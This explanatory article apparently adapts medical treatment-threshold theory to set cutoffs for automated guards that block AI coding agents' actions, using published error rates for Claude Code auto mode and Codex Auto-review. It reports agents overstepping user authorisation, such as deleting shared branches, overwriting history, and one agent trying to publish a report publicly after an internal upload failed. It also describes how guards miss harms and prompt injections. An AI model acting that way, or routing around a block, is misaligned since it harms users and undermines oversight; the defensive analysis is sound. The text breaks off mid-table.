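# Setting probability thresholds for blocking AI actions using clinical decision theory

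## What an automated veto decides, and the medical model behind the cutoff

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, send data, edit files and change live systems. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on a programmer's own computer, with much of the programmer's own access. As a safeguard, they originally prompted the user to approve or refuse a command before it ran. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and with so many to click through, they stopped paying close attention. Both companies now offer to replace the prompts with a guard, a separate model or program that judges each proposed action before it runs and can block it, which is called an automated veto.

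The guard often cannot determine whether an action is harmful, because it has only a partial record of the session, and that record may fit both a harmless and a harmful reading of the action. Blocking at the slightest doubt would make the agent useless, while requiring certainty would block almost nothing. Blocking becomes the better choice at some probability of harm between these extremes. Physicians have had a method for finding the equivalent point since the 1970s, because they regularly have to decide whether to treat a disease that the patient may not have.

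### One action, from proposal to verdict

Anthropic keeps an internal log of times its agents did something the user had not intended. In one case adapted from that log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In git, a version-control program, branches are separate lines of work on the same code. Some exist only on the programmer's machine, and others are on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete every match.

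With a guard in place, the software sends that command to the guard before running it, along with the user's request. Anthropic says its guard would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion can't be undone, and the user may have meant only the local copies. It would do so even though deleting branches is an ordinary part of the clean-up the user asked for. The agent then receives a notice that the action did not run, with a reason, and continues working. It can delete only the local branches, for example, or ask which ones the user meant.

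The command's text doesn't show whether it is harmful, because that depends on which branches the user meant to delete. So there are four possible outcomes. If the user meant only local branches, stopping the deletion is a correct block and letting it run is a missed harm. If the user meant the server's branches too, stopping it is a false block and letting it run is a correct pass.

Invented figures for a busy week make the vocabulary concrete. Suppose a guard judges 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful:

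| | Blocked | Ran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 correct blocks | 4 missed harms | 20 |
| Harmless | 40 false blocks | 9,940 correct passes | 9,980 |
| Total | 56 | 9,944 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. It depends on the agent and its work, not on the guard. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the guard stops, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops, here 40 of 9,980, or 0.4%. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were harmful, here 16 of 56, or 29%. A low false-block rate does not guarantee high precision. This guard stops only about one harmless action in 250, but about seven in ten of its blocks are mistakes because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1.

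All of these describe a guard's record over many actions, whereas a probability of harm describes a single action. A probability of 3% means that among 100 actions that match this one in everything the guard can observe, about three would be harmful. It doesn't measure how bad the harm would be, so overwriting a scratch file and wiping a customer database could both have a 3% probability of harm. The guard blocks any action whose probability of harm is at or above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 5%, it allows an action at 3% and blocks one at 30%. Lowering the cutoff blocks more harmful actions but also more harmless ones.

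How well a cutoff works depends on calibration, which is how closely the guard's probabilities match the actual frequency of harm. If a guard scores 1,000 actions at 2% and about 20 of them prove harmful, it is well calibrated at that score. If 100 prove harmful, the true risk is 10%, and a 5% cutoff will allow these actions even though their risk is twice the limit.

### Two guards in use

Anthropic calls its guard auto mode. It began as a research preview for one class of customers (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan (Anthropic, *Permission modes*).

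Most actions never reach the guard's model. Fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, and users can add their own allow rules. Edits inside the project folder also go through, since version control makes them easy to review. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one allowing every Python command, because it would exempt the most dangerous commands from review. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project, go to a language model, which reviews them in up to two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token (the unit of text that a language model produces), under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, this time with instructions to reason carefully before giving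 a verdict. The guard blocks an action only if it fails both stages, so the second stage can only reduce the number of blocks.

The guard model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the commentary so that the agent's arguments could not lead the guard to a bad decision, and the tool output because attackers hide instructions there. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the guard's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

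The session continues after a block. The agent receives the denial and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to bypass the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a human.

OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, where it may read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands. Auto-review, released in April 2026, judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. Each of the 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and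 asked the user.

The reviewer is itself an agent with one narrow job. It receives more information than auto mode's guard. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists user messages, the visible updates of the agent under review, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request, but not that agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks. After a denial, the agent under review may continue only by a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise must stop and ask. Three consecutive denials, or ten within the last 50 reviews, interrupt that agent's turn.

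Auto-review never examines what happens inside the sandbox, and auto mode allows most edits inside the project folder without checking them.

### The published error rates

Both companies tested their guards against more than one kind of danger. In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, as with the branches. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Exfiltration means sending private data to an outside destination.

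| Guard | Error | Test set and origin | Size | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | False blocks | Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% after the first stage, 0.4% after both | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Missed harms | Real overeager actions from employees' sessions | 52 | 6.6% after the first stage, 17% after both | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Missed harms | Synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1,000 | 1.8% after the first stage, 5.7% after both | Anthropic |
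| Auto-review | False blocks | Real requests at OpenAI that users had approved | Not given | 0.9% (99.1% approved) | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Missed harms | Synthetic overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% (90.3% denied) | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Missed harms | Synthetic prompt injections of three types | Not given | 0.7% (99.3% denied) | Trębacz and colleagues |

The second stage of auto mode buys a great deal of quiet. If all 10,000 real calls were harmless, it cut the false blocks from about 850 to about 40. In exchange, the share of real overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. That last figure rests on about nine misses among 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. (No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that one is presumably an average over repeated runs.)

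OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but the test sets differ too much to show which is better. Anthropic collected its cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, while OpenAI's cases are synthetic. Synthetic cases may be easier, since auto mode missed only 5.7% of its own synthetic set, though that set covers a different kind of harm. The false-block rates are not directly comparable either. OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of the requests that reached the reviewer, and as a share of everything the agent did, it is 0.07%. OpenAI also assumes that users were right to approve what they approved, which is doubtful when people click through prompts.

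In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the guard treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the guard's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

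Later tests had somewhat better results. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in a study of 1,053 paid testers. The guard missed 12% of the synthetic cases that the safety company Apollo Research used to attack it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the guard, because even without one, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The same test is more informative about Auto-review. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex's unguarded mode and 5.83% with Auto-review on, a cut of roughly 70%. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published these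 figures after OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review.

### A cutoff that nobody wrote down

Each guard returns a verdict under a written policy rather than reporting a probability and comparing it with a limit. Auto mode's model checks the action against a list of block rules, then exceptions, then what the user authorised. The list had more than twenty entries at launch and has grown considerably since. It now includes force pushes, production deployments and printing live passwords. Similarly, Codex's reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

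Any guard that blocks some doubtful actions and passes others still has a cutoff, the degree of doubt at which its verdict changes, whether or not anyone chose it. The instruction to err on the side of blocking lowers that cutoff. Anthropic has since introduced a rule for exfiltration that no approval can override, which amounts to a cutoff of zero for anything the guard places in that category. But when a cutoff is set through wording, nobody can read its value from the text. An operator who thinks a missed harm is fifty times as bad as a false block can check whether the policy reflects that ratio only by running it on many labelled cases and inferring the cutoff from the results.

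In the code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, an early version of OpenAI's reviewer automatically approved a request only when its "risk_score" was below 80. This cutoff is on a score rather than a probability. Without checking how often actions scored 80 turn out to be harmful, we can't tell whether that score corresponds to a 5% chance of harm or a 60% one.

### The physician's version of the problem

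In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted explained in the journal *Science* how symbolic logic, probability and value theory could describe a physician's reasoning in diagnosis. They included value theory because a diagnosis leads to a choice of treatment, which depends on how good or bad the possible results are as well as how likely they are. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this into a usable rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease.

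Their rule rests on the treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. The physician treats only if the probability is higher. The threshold equals the harm of needless treatment divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treatment to a patient who needs it. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter introducing the method to clinicians, gives the example of a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lung. The definitive test needs an injected contrast agent, and some patients are allergic to it. Many physicians say that for such a patient they would start blood-thinning drugs at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot. At 5%, they would treat 19 patients without a clot for every one who has one. They accept this because they judge a missed clot to be far worse than an unnecessary course of drugs.

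A physician can often run a test first, but a test is not worth doing if its result could not change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added two further thresholds. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, the physician should treat without testing. The test is worth its risks only between the two, where its result decides the treatment.

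The model carries over to the veto almost term by term:

| Medicine | Automated veto |
|---|---|
| The patient has the disease | The proposed action is harmful |
| Treatment | Block |
| Treating a healthy patient | False block |
| Leaving a sick patient untreated | Missed harm |
| A further test | A further check, such as a second model or a question to the user |
| Prevalence | Base rate |
| Sensitivity | Catch rate |
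| False-positive rate | False-block rate |
| Positive predictive value | Precision |
| Treatment threshold | Cutoff |

Auto mode's two stages already resemble common medical practice, where doctors start with a cheap screening test that raises many false alarms, then give a slower, more accurate test to the patients it flags.

In one respect the model suits guards better than physicians. It picks the option with the best average result. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* defends this on the ground that a physician who follows the model will see the most good outcomes over a lifetime of decisions, but that does little to reassure an individual patient. A guard may judge thousands of actions in a week, nearly all of them minor, so for most of its work the operator experiences the average result.

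Other features of the veto have no close medical counterpart. Whether a deletion is harmful can depend on what the user meant by "old branches", which the user may not have decided, whereas the presence of a tumour doesn't depend on what the patient says. A false block also does unusually little harm for an error. According to Anthropic, it typically leads to one retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. Finally, attackers will change how a prompt injection looks to get it past the veto, and a radiologist looking for an embolism faces no such adversary.

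*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a veto based on a probability cutoff. It describes a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and that could guard against harmful actions by other AIs. The system would first consider the plausible readings of a safety rule. For example, a rule against destroying colleagues' work might or might not cover a branch that nobody has touched for a year. It would then estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of those readings, and reject the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The full system is still a research plan, but the paper suggests that existing language models could fill the role in the meantime. The paper ties the threshold to "our risk tolerances", which Pauker and Kassirer's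 rule offers a way to turn into a number.

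## Working out the cutoff from the costs of the two errors

Pauker and Kassirer's rule turns a tolerance for risk into a number by comparing the average result of treating with the average result of not treating. The comparison requires four values, because the physician may or may not treat and the patient may or may not be sick. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) expresses these values as utilities, which measure how good each outcome is in whatever unit suits the decision, such as years of life or money. A guard's decision has four corresponding values. Estimating them roughly is most of the operator's work, because calculating the cutoff then takes one line of arithmetic.

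### From four outcomes to one number

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Call the utility of treating a sick patient U1, of treating a healthy one U2, of leaving a sick one untreated U3 and of leaving a healthy one untreated U4. Over many patients with the same p, the average results are:

Treating: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Not treating: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Treating is at least as good when its total is at least as large. Collecting the terms for sick patients on one side and those for healthy patients on the other gives:

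p × (U1 − U3) ≥ (1 − p) × (U4 − U2)

The benefit, B = U1 − U3, is what a sick patient gains from treatment, and the harm, H = U4 − U2, is what a healthy patient loses from it. Solving for p gives the treatment threshold, H / (H + B).

For a guard, blocking takes the place of treatment. L is the loss that a block averts when the action is harmful, and C is the cost of a block when the action is harmless. The guard should block when:

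pL ≥ (1 − p)C

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pL ≥ C − pC, so p(C + L) ≥ C, and therefore:

cutoff = C / (C + L)

If L is 19 times C, for example, the cutoff is 1/20, or 5%. Blocking 100 actions that each have a 5% probability of harm would, on average, prevent five losses of 19C each and incur 95 costs of C each, so both total 95C.

L and C are each the difference in harm between two outcomes, but it is easy to enter the full harm of one outcome by mistake. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with a model that estimates a woman's risk of ovarian cancer before surgery. Each outcome's score is the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for needless surgery on a benign tumour and 0 for a benign tumour correctly left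 alone. L is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 and C is 5 − 0 = 5, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

A 6% threshold produces many more errors than necessary. In the study's data, 41% of the patients had cancer, and a threshold of 31% gave the fewest wrong classifications. Per 1,000 patients, the 31% threshold would miss about 49 cancers and send about 89 women to needless surgery, or 138 errors in all. The 6% threshold would miss about 8 cancers and send about 230 women to needless surgery, or 238 errors. Yet by the relative harms given above, the errors at 31% do about 2.4 times as much harm in total. An operator who tunes a guard for the highest accuracy is treating a missed harm and a false block as equally bad, knowingly or not.

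| Cost ratio (L/C) | Cutoff | Harmful actions among 1,000 at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 99 | 1% | 10 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1 |

When a loss is many times as bad as a false block, the cutoff is close to 1 divided by that ratio. An operator who is unsure whether the ratio is 100 or 200 is therefore unsure whether the cutoff should be about 1% or 0.5%. That range is still far narrower than most people would give if asked for a cutoff directly.

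### Reading a cutoff backwards

The formula also gives the cost ratio behind any cutoff p, which is (1 − p)/p. A 5% cutoff implies that a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false block, and a 20% cutoff implies that it is four times as bad. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, argue that few physicians use Pauker and Kassirer's rule because it requires them to assign a value to every outcome in advance. They propose starting from the patient's probability instead. One of their cases is a healthy 35-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her when she needs it would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. A physician may be able to judge whether that is true without assigning a value to either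 error.

If a guard blocked a command at a 0.5% probability of harm, someone reviewing that decision has to ask whether the harm would have been at least 199 times as bad as the interruption.

The same arithmetic applies to auto mode's second stage, which lowered the false-block rate by 8.1 percentage points and raised the miss rate on real overeager actions by 10.4. Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 actions are harmful, as in the invented week above. The second stage then releases about 808 harmless actions and two harmful ones, so each released action has about a 0.26% chance of being harmful. Releasing them is right only if a missed harm is less than about 390 times as bad as a false block, which is probably true of losing an afternoon's work but probably not of losing a production database. The estimate is rough because it rests on 52 overeager actions and an assumed base rate. If a tenth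 as many actions were harmful, the break-even ratio would be about 3,900.

### Where the base rate enters

The base rate of harmful actions affects the decision through p, not through the cutoff C / (C + L). Suppose that one kind of command, say a bulk deletion outside the project folder, is 50 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. If 20 in 10,000 actions are harmful, the probability of harm for such a command is about 9%. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, it is about 0.5%. With a cutoff of 1% in both settings, the guard should block the command in the first and allow it in the second. Also lowering the cutoff because harmful actions are common would count the base rate twice.

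Wynants and colleagues point out that the best threshold depends on costs alone only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are accurate. Otherwise it also depends on how common the disease is and on the model's error rates at each possible threshold. A limit on an uncalibrated score, like the 80 in OpenAI's early reviewer, may therefore suit one team but not another with the same costs.

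### When a block averts only part of the harm

Treatments sometimes fail, and so do blocks. The agent may do the same damage with a different command, or some of the damage may already have happened. Let D be the full damage if the action runs, and e the share of it that a block averts. Assume also that a block costs C whether or not the action was harmful, since the agent has to find another way in either case. The net gain from blocking a harmful action is then eD − C. Using that as L gives:

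cutoff = C / (C + eD − C) = C / (eD)

Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a cutoff of the same form for drugs. They divide the harm of treatment by the product of the disease's harm and the share of that harm the drug prevents. If a block costs $2 and the damage would be $200, the cutoff is 1% when blocks always work. If the agent goes on to do the same damage after half of its blocks, the cutoff rises to 2%, because each block still costs $2 but prevents only half as much damage on average. When the damage a block would prevent on average (eD) is less than the cost of the block (C), the cutoff exceeds 100% and blocking is never worthwhile.

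For auto mode, e is probably high, since the agent usually finds a safer route after a block. But in one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which auto mode denied. A false block leaves an agent in much the same position as a failed upload, so the harm it does depends partly on whether the guard catches what the agent tries next.

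### Counting the same risk twice

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn of an error that arises when the definition of the disease includes the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and might stay on the blood thinner rivaroxaban to prevent another. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on placebo had a new clot. They calculate that the drug prevented 81.2% of new clots, and they put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. An analyst who defines the disease as a new clot might divide 4.8% by 81.2% of 7.1%, which gives a threshold of 83%, at which almost nobody would receive the drug. This counts the risk of a new clot twice, because the physician already compares that risk with the threshold. Leaving that risk out of the threshold gives 4.8% divided by 81.2%, or 5.9%.

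A guard's designer can make the same mistake by leaving "harmful" vague. Suppose a command has a 2% chance of exceeding what the user authorised, one in ten unauthorised commands destroys data worth $2,000, and a false block costs $2.

- If harmful means unauthorised, p is 2%, the average loss is $200 and the cutoff is about 1%, so the guard blocks.
- If harmful means destructive, p is 0.2%, the loss is $2,000 and the cutoff is about 0.1%, so the guard again blocks.
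- If the designer combines the 0.2% probability with the $200 loss, the guard allows the command, because the one-in-ten chance has reduced both numbers.

To avoid this, the people who label the guard's test cases and the people who set the value of L need to use the same written definition of harm.

### Pricing the errors in money

A false block wastes computation, delays work and takes someone's time to sort out. A missed harm might lead to redone work, restoring backups, downtime and injury to customers. Money is a convenient common unit for all of these, but it can mislead when a loss would be ruinous. A company that would not survive losing $200,000 should enter a figure higher than $200,000 for that loss.

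With invented but plausible prices, the cutoff varies enormously:

| Situation | C | L | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at the keyboard; the command might destroy some recent work | $2 | $200 | About 1% |
| Developer at the keyboard; the command might destroy a database | $2 | $200,000 | About 0.001% |
| Unattended overnight run that a block would halt; the command might destroy some recent work | $300 | $200 | 60% |

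A uniform cutoff of 5% would work badly in two of these situations. The guard would allow a command with a 2% chance of destroying the database, an expected loss of $4,000, to avoid a $2 interruption. It would also halt the overnight run over a 5% chance of losing $200, at an average cost of $285, to prevent an expected loss of $10.

The 60% cutoff looks reckless, since the guard would allow commands that are more likely than not to be harmful. Wynants and colleagues note that thresholds in medicine rarely go above 50%, because missing a serious illness is generally worse than intervening needlessly. The cutoff is higher here because the setup is fragile, and a single block wastes the whole night. Reducing the cost of an error is often better than arguing about how many errors to accept. If the agent can carry on with other work after a block, C might fall to $5 and the cutoff to 2.4%. Frequent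 backups would also reduce L.

Cutoffs should therefore differ by class of action, just as a physician needs a higher probability of disease to justify surgery than to justify a scan. Anthropic built a severity scale to grade past sessions, and it could serve as a starting point. A 0 is fully reversible and local, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. The scores only rank the harms, and leaking the source code is more than 10/7 as bad as deleting some rows, so an operator would still have to estimate how bad each level is.

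A command's text is often not enough to classify it. The git command that discards all uncommitted changes does no harm if there aren't any, but may destroy a day's work if there are. Auto mode's guard now receives the state of the repository before evaluating such a command. It also checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination, since sending code to the team's own server is routine but sending it to a public one could be a leak. Checks like these improve the estimates of both L and p.

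When a command threatens several losses, the operator should multiply each loss by its probability and add the results. For example, a command might have a 1% chance of destroying $200 of work and a 0.01% chance of destroying a $200,000 database. The expected losses are $2 and $20, so the possible database loss is most of the reason to block the command. A guard that reported only "about a 1% chance of harm", with $200 as the typical loss, would treat the command as borderline.

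### False blocks that cost more than they seem to

Most false blocks do little harm, but an average over routine work can hide the few that do serious harm. Evidence comes from a trial published in 2010. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania changed the software that doctors use to prescribe drugs so that it blocked orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes the change as a "nearly hard stop". Doctors could get past it only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. Some patients do need both, including some people with HIV.

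The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the block or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The desired result was that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of an alert. This happened after 57.2% of alerts with the block and 13.5% with the usual practice. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the blocked group had gone without a drug when they needed it, though none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical.

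The trial is evidence that false blocks can be dangerous, but not that these blocks injured anyone. Of the 194 alerts the block produced, 111 led to the desired response, about 85 more than would have at the success rate of usual practice. Whether avoiding 85 combinations is worth four delays depends on how many of the 85 would have led to a serious bleed, which the alert counts don't measure.

For an AI agent, the equivalent is a block that stops an urgent repair. Suppose that 99 out of 100 false blocks cost $2 each, and the hundredth comes during an outage and costs $2,000. The average cost is about $22, which raises the cutoff against a $200 loss from 1% to about 10%. It would be better to treat outages as a separate class, so that a rare and expensive kind of block doesn't raise the cutoff for all other actions.

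### Asking people for the ratio

Many losses, such as a customer's trust or a colleague's half-finished draft, have no obvious price. The operator can instead ask people how many times worse one error is than the other. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking how many false positives someone would tolerate to find one true case. If finding one ovarian cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 16), or about 6%. They recommend asking for upper and lower bounds, since few people have an exact figure in mind. For a guard, the question might be how many harmless commands it may block to save one piece of work that has no backup. Answers between 50 and 200 would put the cutoff between about 2% and 0.5%.

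In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) used a dual visual analogue scale, a pair of lines on which people mark how large they think the benefit and the harm are. The two marks give the ratio, so nobody has to name a number.

One can also infer the ratio from the choices clinicians make. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) gave 200 American and Swiss clinicians short invented cases. They varied the stated probability of disease at random and asked whether the clinician would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, the treatment threshold was 76% among the Americans and 58% among the Swiss. The Americans had the lower threshold for influenza (55% versus 68%) and pneumonia (48% versus 64%),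 though chance could explain both of those differences.

Putting these figures into the formula would be a mistake, because the clinicians could also order tests. The 76% is the probability at which they would treat without further testing, which is the upper of the two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Used in the formula, it would imply that missing a heart attack is only about a third as bad as treating someone who isn't having one, which is hard to believe. An operator who wants a cost ratio from vignettes should offer only two answers, allow and block, and should try out the wording first. Two of the five vignettes, on leg clots and urinary infections, produced results that were hard to interpret, and Ebell and colleagues suspect poor wording.

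The answer also depends on who is asked. Physicians' valuations tend to differ from those of patients, and Wynants and colleagues consider the patients' views more important. Patients also differ from one another. In the rivaroxaban example, Djulbegovic and colleagues report that most patients consider a major bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which gives a threshold of 4.4%. With the same medical evidence, the threshold is 0.3% for someone who considers a clot 22 times as bad as a bleed and 5.9% for someone who considers them equally bad. With AI agents, the two errors also often affect different people. Developers put up with the false blocks, while customers suffer if their data leaks, so a ratio that comes only from developers will probably give too little weight to leaks.

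### What one invented ratio did to a guard

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a guard with explicit penalties for errors and tested it on 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The guard used fixed rules for clear cases and a language model's risk score for the rest, and it either allowed an action or escalated it to a person. The penalty was 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval and 1 for escalating a safe one. With these values, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

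Turan attributes this to the 50:1 ratio and says that a less extreme ratio would change the result. The choice of cases probably matters at least as much, because about two-thirds of the actions were unsafe to run without approval. With that mix, a guard with no information about individual actions would do best to escalate them all, even if both errors were weighted equally. In everyday use, perhaps one action in several hundred is harmful, so a reasonably accurate guard would allow most actions even at the 2% cutoff that a ratio of about 50 gives. The penalty of 1 for escalating a safe action may also be too low, since it leaves out the reviewer's growing fatigue, which Turan simulates separately.

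Turan chose the labels and decided how bad each error would be, and other people might have chosen differently. To estimate how much reviewers disagree, Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. This is weak evidence of how much real reviewers differ, because the roles were simulated and designed to have different attitudes to risk. But it does show why "Is this risky?" is a poor question for setting a cutoff. Two people can agree that installing a software package has a 1% chance of causing trouble, yet give opposite answers because they disagree about how bad the trouble would be. Asking about the probability and the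 harm separately shows where they disagree.

### Losses too large to price

As L grows, the cutoff shrinks towards zero. With false blocks at $2, a possible loss of $2 billion gives a cutoff of about one in a billion. No guard can reliably tell a command with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing that loss from one with a one-in-a-million chance, so in practice a guard using this cutoff would block nearly everything. Treating the loss as infinite is worse, because if allowing an action and blocking it both have some chance of leading to catastrophe, both have an infinite expected loss and the formula cannot rank them.

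A company could cap L at the most it could itself lose. L would then be finite and the arithmetic workable, but the calculation would leave out the harm to everyone else, which is most of the harm in the worst catastrophes.

An absolute prohibition removes the need to weigh the two errors against each other. Auto mode's ban on exfiltration is one example of what Anthropic calls "hard denies", and organisations can add their own. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The advantage is that the guard no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which is where it went wrong in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. But it still has to judge whether the action belongs to the banned category, and that judgement needs its own cutoff. Uploading code to an outside server, for example, may be a leak or a delivery to a contractor, depending on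 whose server it is. A user who leaves auto mode for one legitimate upload also loses its protection for whatever else the agent does in the meantime. Prohibitions therefore work best where legitimate cases are rare and a person can easily handle them by hand.

Another option is to set the largest share of harmful actions that the guard may miss, say 1%, and then choose the cutoff that meets this target with the fewest false blocks. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. It doesn't require putting a number on the harm of a catastrophe, and an operator can check it on labelled cases. However, it doesn't limit the number of false blocks. On the hard cases in Turan's test, catching every harmful action meant escalating nearly every safe one too. A maximum miss rate doesn't limit the number of catastrophes either, since ten times as many attacks will produce ten times as many misses.

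A risk cap limits the probability of catastrophe. The guard might block any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all of a company's backups, however inconvenient the block. The rule is easy to state and still applies when someone is in a hurry. But it depends on estimates of very small probabilities, which are the hardest to get right. It also still involves weighing the two errors against each other, because a cap of one in a million implies that the catastrophe is about a million times as bad as a false block. The operator should check whether they believe that.

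*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the "Scientist AI" proposal, with a guardrail that instead limits how much releasing a prediction can increase risk. The designers first specify a harmful event. The system then estimates the probability of that event if it releases the prediction and if it withholds it, and converts both estimates to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). It withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more. Danger that would exist either way therefore does not count against the release. A separate limit applies to the whole deployment.

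However, log-odds measure proportional change. Raising the probability of harm from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 20% to 30% adds only about 0.5. With a limit of 1, the guardrail would stop the first increase, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and permit the second, which is ten points. An operator who adopts such a cap for an agent should also add an absolute limit.

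Most actions need none of these rules, because the losses are finite and C / (C + L) gives a usable cutoff. Where a catastrophe is possible, it seems best to prohibit the few categories of action with almost no legitimate use and apply a risk cap to actions that are sometimes necessary, such as changes to a live database. A maximum miss rate is more useful for checking the guard than for choosing the cutoff, because it doesn't account for the harm from false blocks.

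All of these rules become unreliable when stopping is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an action is the cautious choice, and they say that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a database, with a 2% chance of losing the data if it continues and a 5% chance if it stops. Blocking the agent would then increase the risk, and no cutoff applied to the 2% alone can correct for that. The guard has to compare both probabilities, and it needs a safer default than refusing, such as returning the database to its last saved state.

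## Estimating how often proposed actions are harmful

The cutoff depends only on how bad it is to block a harmless action or allow a harmful one, but the probability of harm that the guard compares with the cutoff also depends on how common harmful actions are. When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions that even an accurate guard blocks are harmless. Published figures give only a rough idea of how common harmful actions are, so an operator has to estimate the base rate from their own traffic.

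### One guard at three base rates

Suppose a guard judges 100,000 actions with auto mode's published error rates, a catch rate of 83% and a false-block rate of 0.4%. The base rates in this table are illustrative:

| Base rate | Harmful actions | Correct blocks | False blocks | Precision |
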